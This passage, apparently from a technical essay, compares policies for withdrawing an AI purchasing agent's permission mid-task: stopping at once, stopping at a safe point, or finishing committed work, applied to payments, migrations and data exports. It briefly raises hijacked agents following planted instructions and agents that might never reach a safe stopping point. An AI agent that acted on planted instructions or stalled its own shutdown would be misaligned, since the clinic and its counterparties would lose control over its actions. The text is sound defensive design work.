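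Under AADP, a refund request has to pass the same checks as any other action, which helps prevent a hijacked agent from using "undo" to redirect money.

### Three ways to end a task

A party that withdraws permission in the middle of a job has three main policies to choose from:

- stop at once, blocking every further step;
- stop at the next safe point, letting the agent continue until the work is in a state that both sides can leave as it is;
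- finish what is committed, refusing new work but allowing steps that a committed action makes necessary, such as paying for gloves that have left the warehouse.

Stopping at once makes sense for a clinic that suspects its agent is following planted instructions, because every further step could do harm. It can also help the distributor, since a hijacked agent's orders are likely to end in disputes. But if the clinic has only found a better price, an abrupt stop shifts costs to the distributor, which may have packed 20 boxes for an order that nobody will complete.

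Letting the agent continue to a safe point spares both sides from sorting out a half-finished job, but the agent keeps some of its authority for longer. If the model decides when the work is safe to leave, stopping depends on the agent's cooperation, and a hijacked agent might never reach that point. The clinic's host should define the safe points in advance, allow only the calls needed to reach the next one, and end the access at a fixed deadline.

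Completing actions that are already committed protects a counterparty that relied on the permission in good faith. A distributor that ships on credit needs to know that the clinic can't escape the bill by revoking its agent's access. The clinic also benefits, because suppliers would otherwise demand payment in advance. But the distributor may rush to commit the remaining work when it hears of the withdrawal. To prevent this, the clinic should first apply the enforcement it controls, then immediately notify the distributor. Signed receipts from the distributor, like those in Zhu and Wang's protocol, can help settle which actions came before the cut-off.

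Whichever policy it chooses, the clinic should notify the distributor promptly. It doesn't need to give a reason, but if it says nothing, the distributor may mistake the silence for a network fault and keep holding stock. The clinic should also provide a record of what its agent did, including requests whose outcome is unknown, so that both sides can compare records. AADP's four outcomes would suit this record, although Saha designed them for reports inside one organisation.

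Finally, the clinic should release anything that others are holding for it, such as the van. Once the agent has lost its permission, this requires a separate grant, as refunds do. The freight company can protect itself by giving each hold an expiry time.

### A payment, a migration and an export

The best policy depends on what a half-finished job leaves behind.

| Job | Stop at once | Stop at the next safe point | Finish what is committed |
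|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for gloves | Prevents a capture that hasn't happened, but may leave shipped goods unpaid | Ends with the money either captured or released | Pays for shipped goods and orders nothing more |
| Database migration | May leave records split between two formats | Ends after a complete batch or a tested stage | Keeps completed batches and makes them usable |
| Data export | Prevents the disclosure of the remaining records | Discloses the rest of the current batch | Sends what has already passed the commit point |

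The clinic should stop the payment at once if the distributor hasn't shipped anything. The provider then releases its hold on the money, and neither side loses much. If the gloves have already left the warehouse, the clinic should pay for them, but not necessarily through the purchasing agent. If the clinic suspects the agent, an employee can compare the invoice with the delivery and pay by another route. If the capture request has timed out, the clinic has to check the request's status with the provider before anyone pays again.

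Suppose an outside firm's agent is moving 10,000 of a clinic's supplier records to a new database in batches of 500, and the clinic withdraws permission after 4,700. If each batch is a single transaction, the database discards the 200 records in the unfinished batch and keeps the first 4,500. Stopping there is safe only if the clinic's software can read from both databases. Otherwise, the agent has to finish the migration or undo it, and either requires permission. Before the work begins, the firm and the clinic should agree on where the agent can safely stop and what it may do after permission is withdrawn. If the agent is deleting or corrupting records, the clinic should stop it immediately and restore a backup.

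A data export is the clearest case for stopping at once, because each further record sent is a disclosure that nobody can undo. Letting the job finish would not stop a theft like the one at Cloudflare, where the export took just over three minutes. The exporting service should check permission before each small batch, because a single check at the start can't stop the export if permission ends partway through.

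In *ResidualAuth* (2026), an agent schedules an export, and its organisation then revokes the grant to the agent's manager. The export may continue only if someone else's independent grant still permits it. If it stops partway, the sender should tell the recipient that the file is incomplete, since the recipient might otherwise assume that a missing customer has closed their account.
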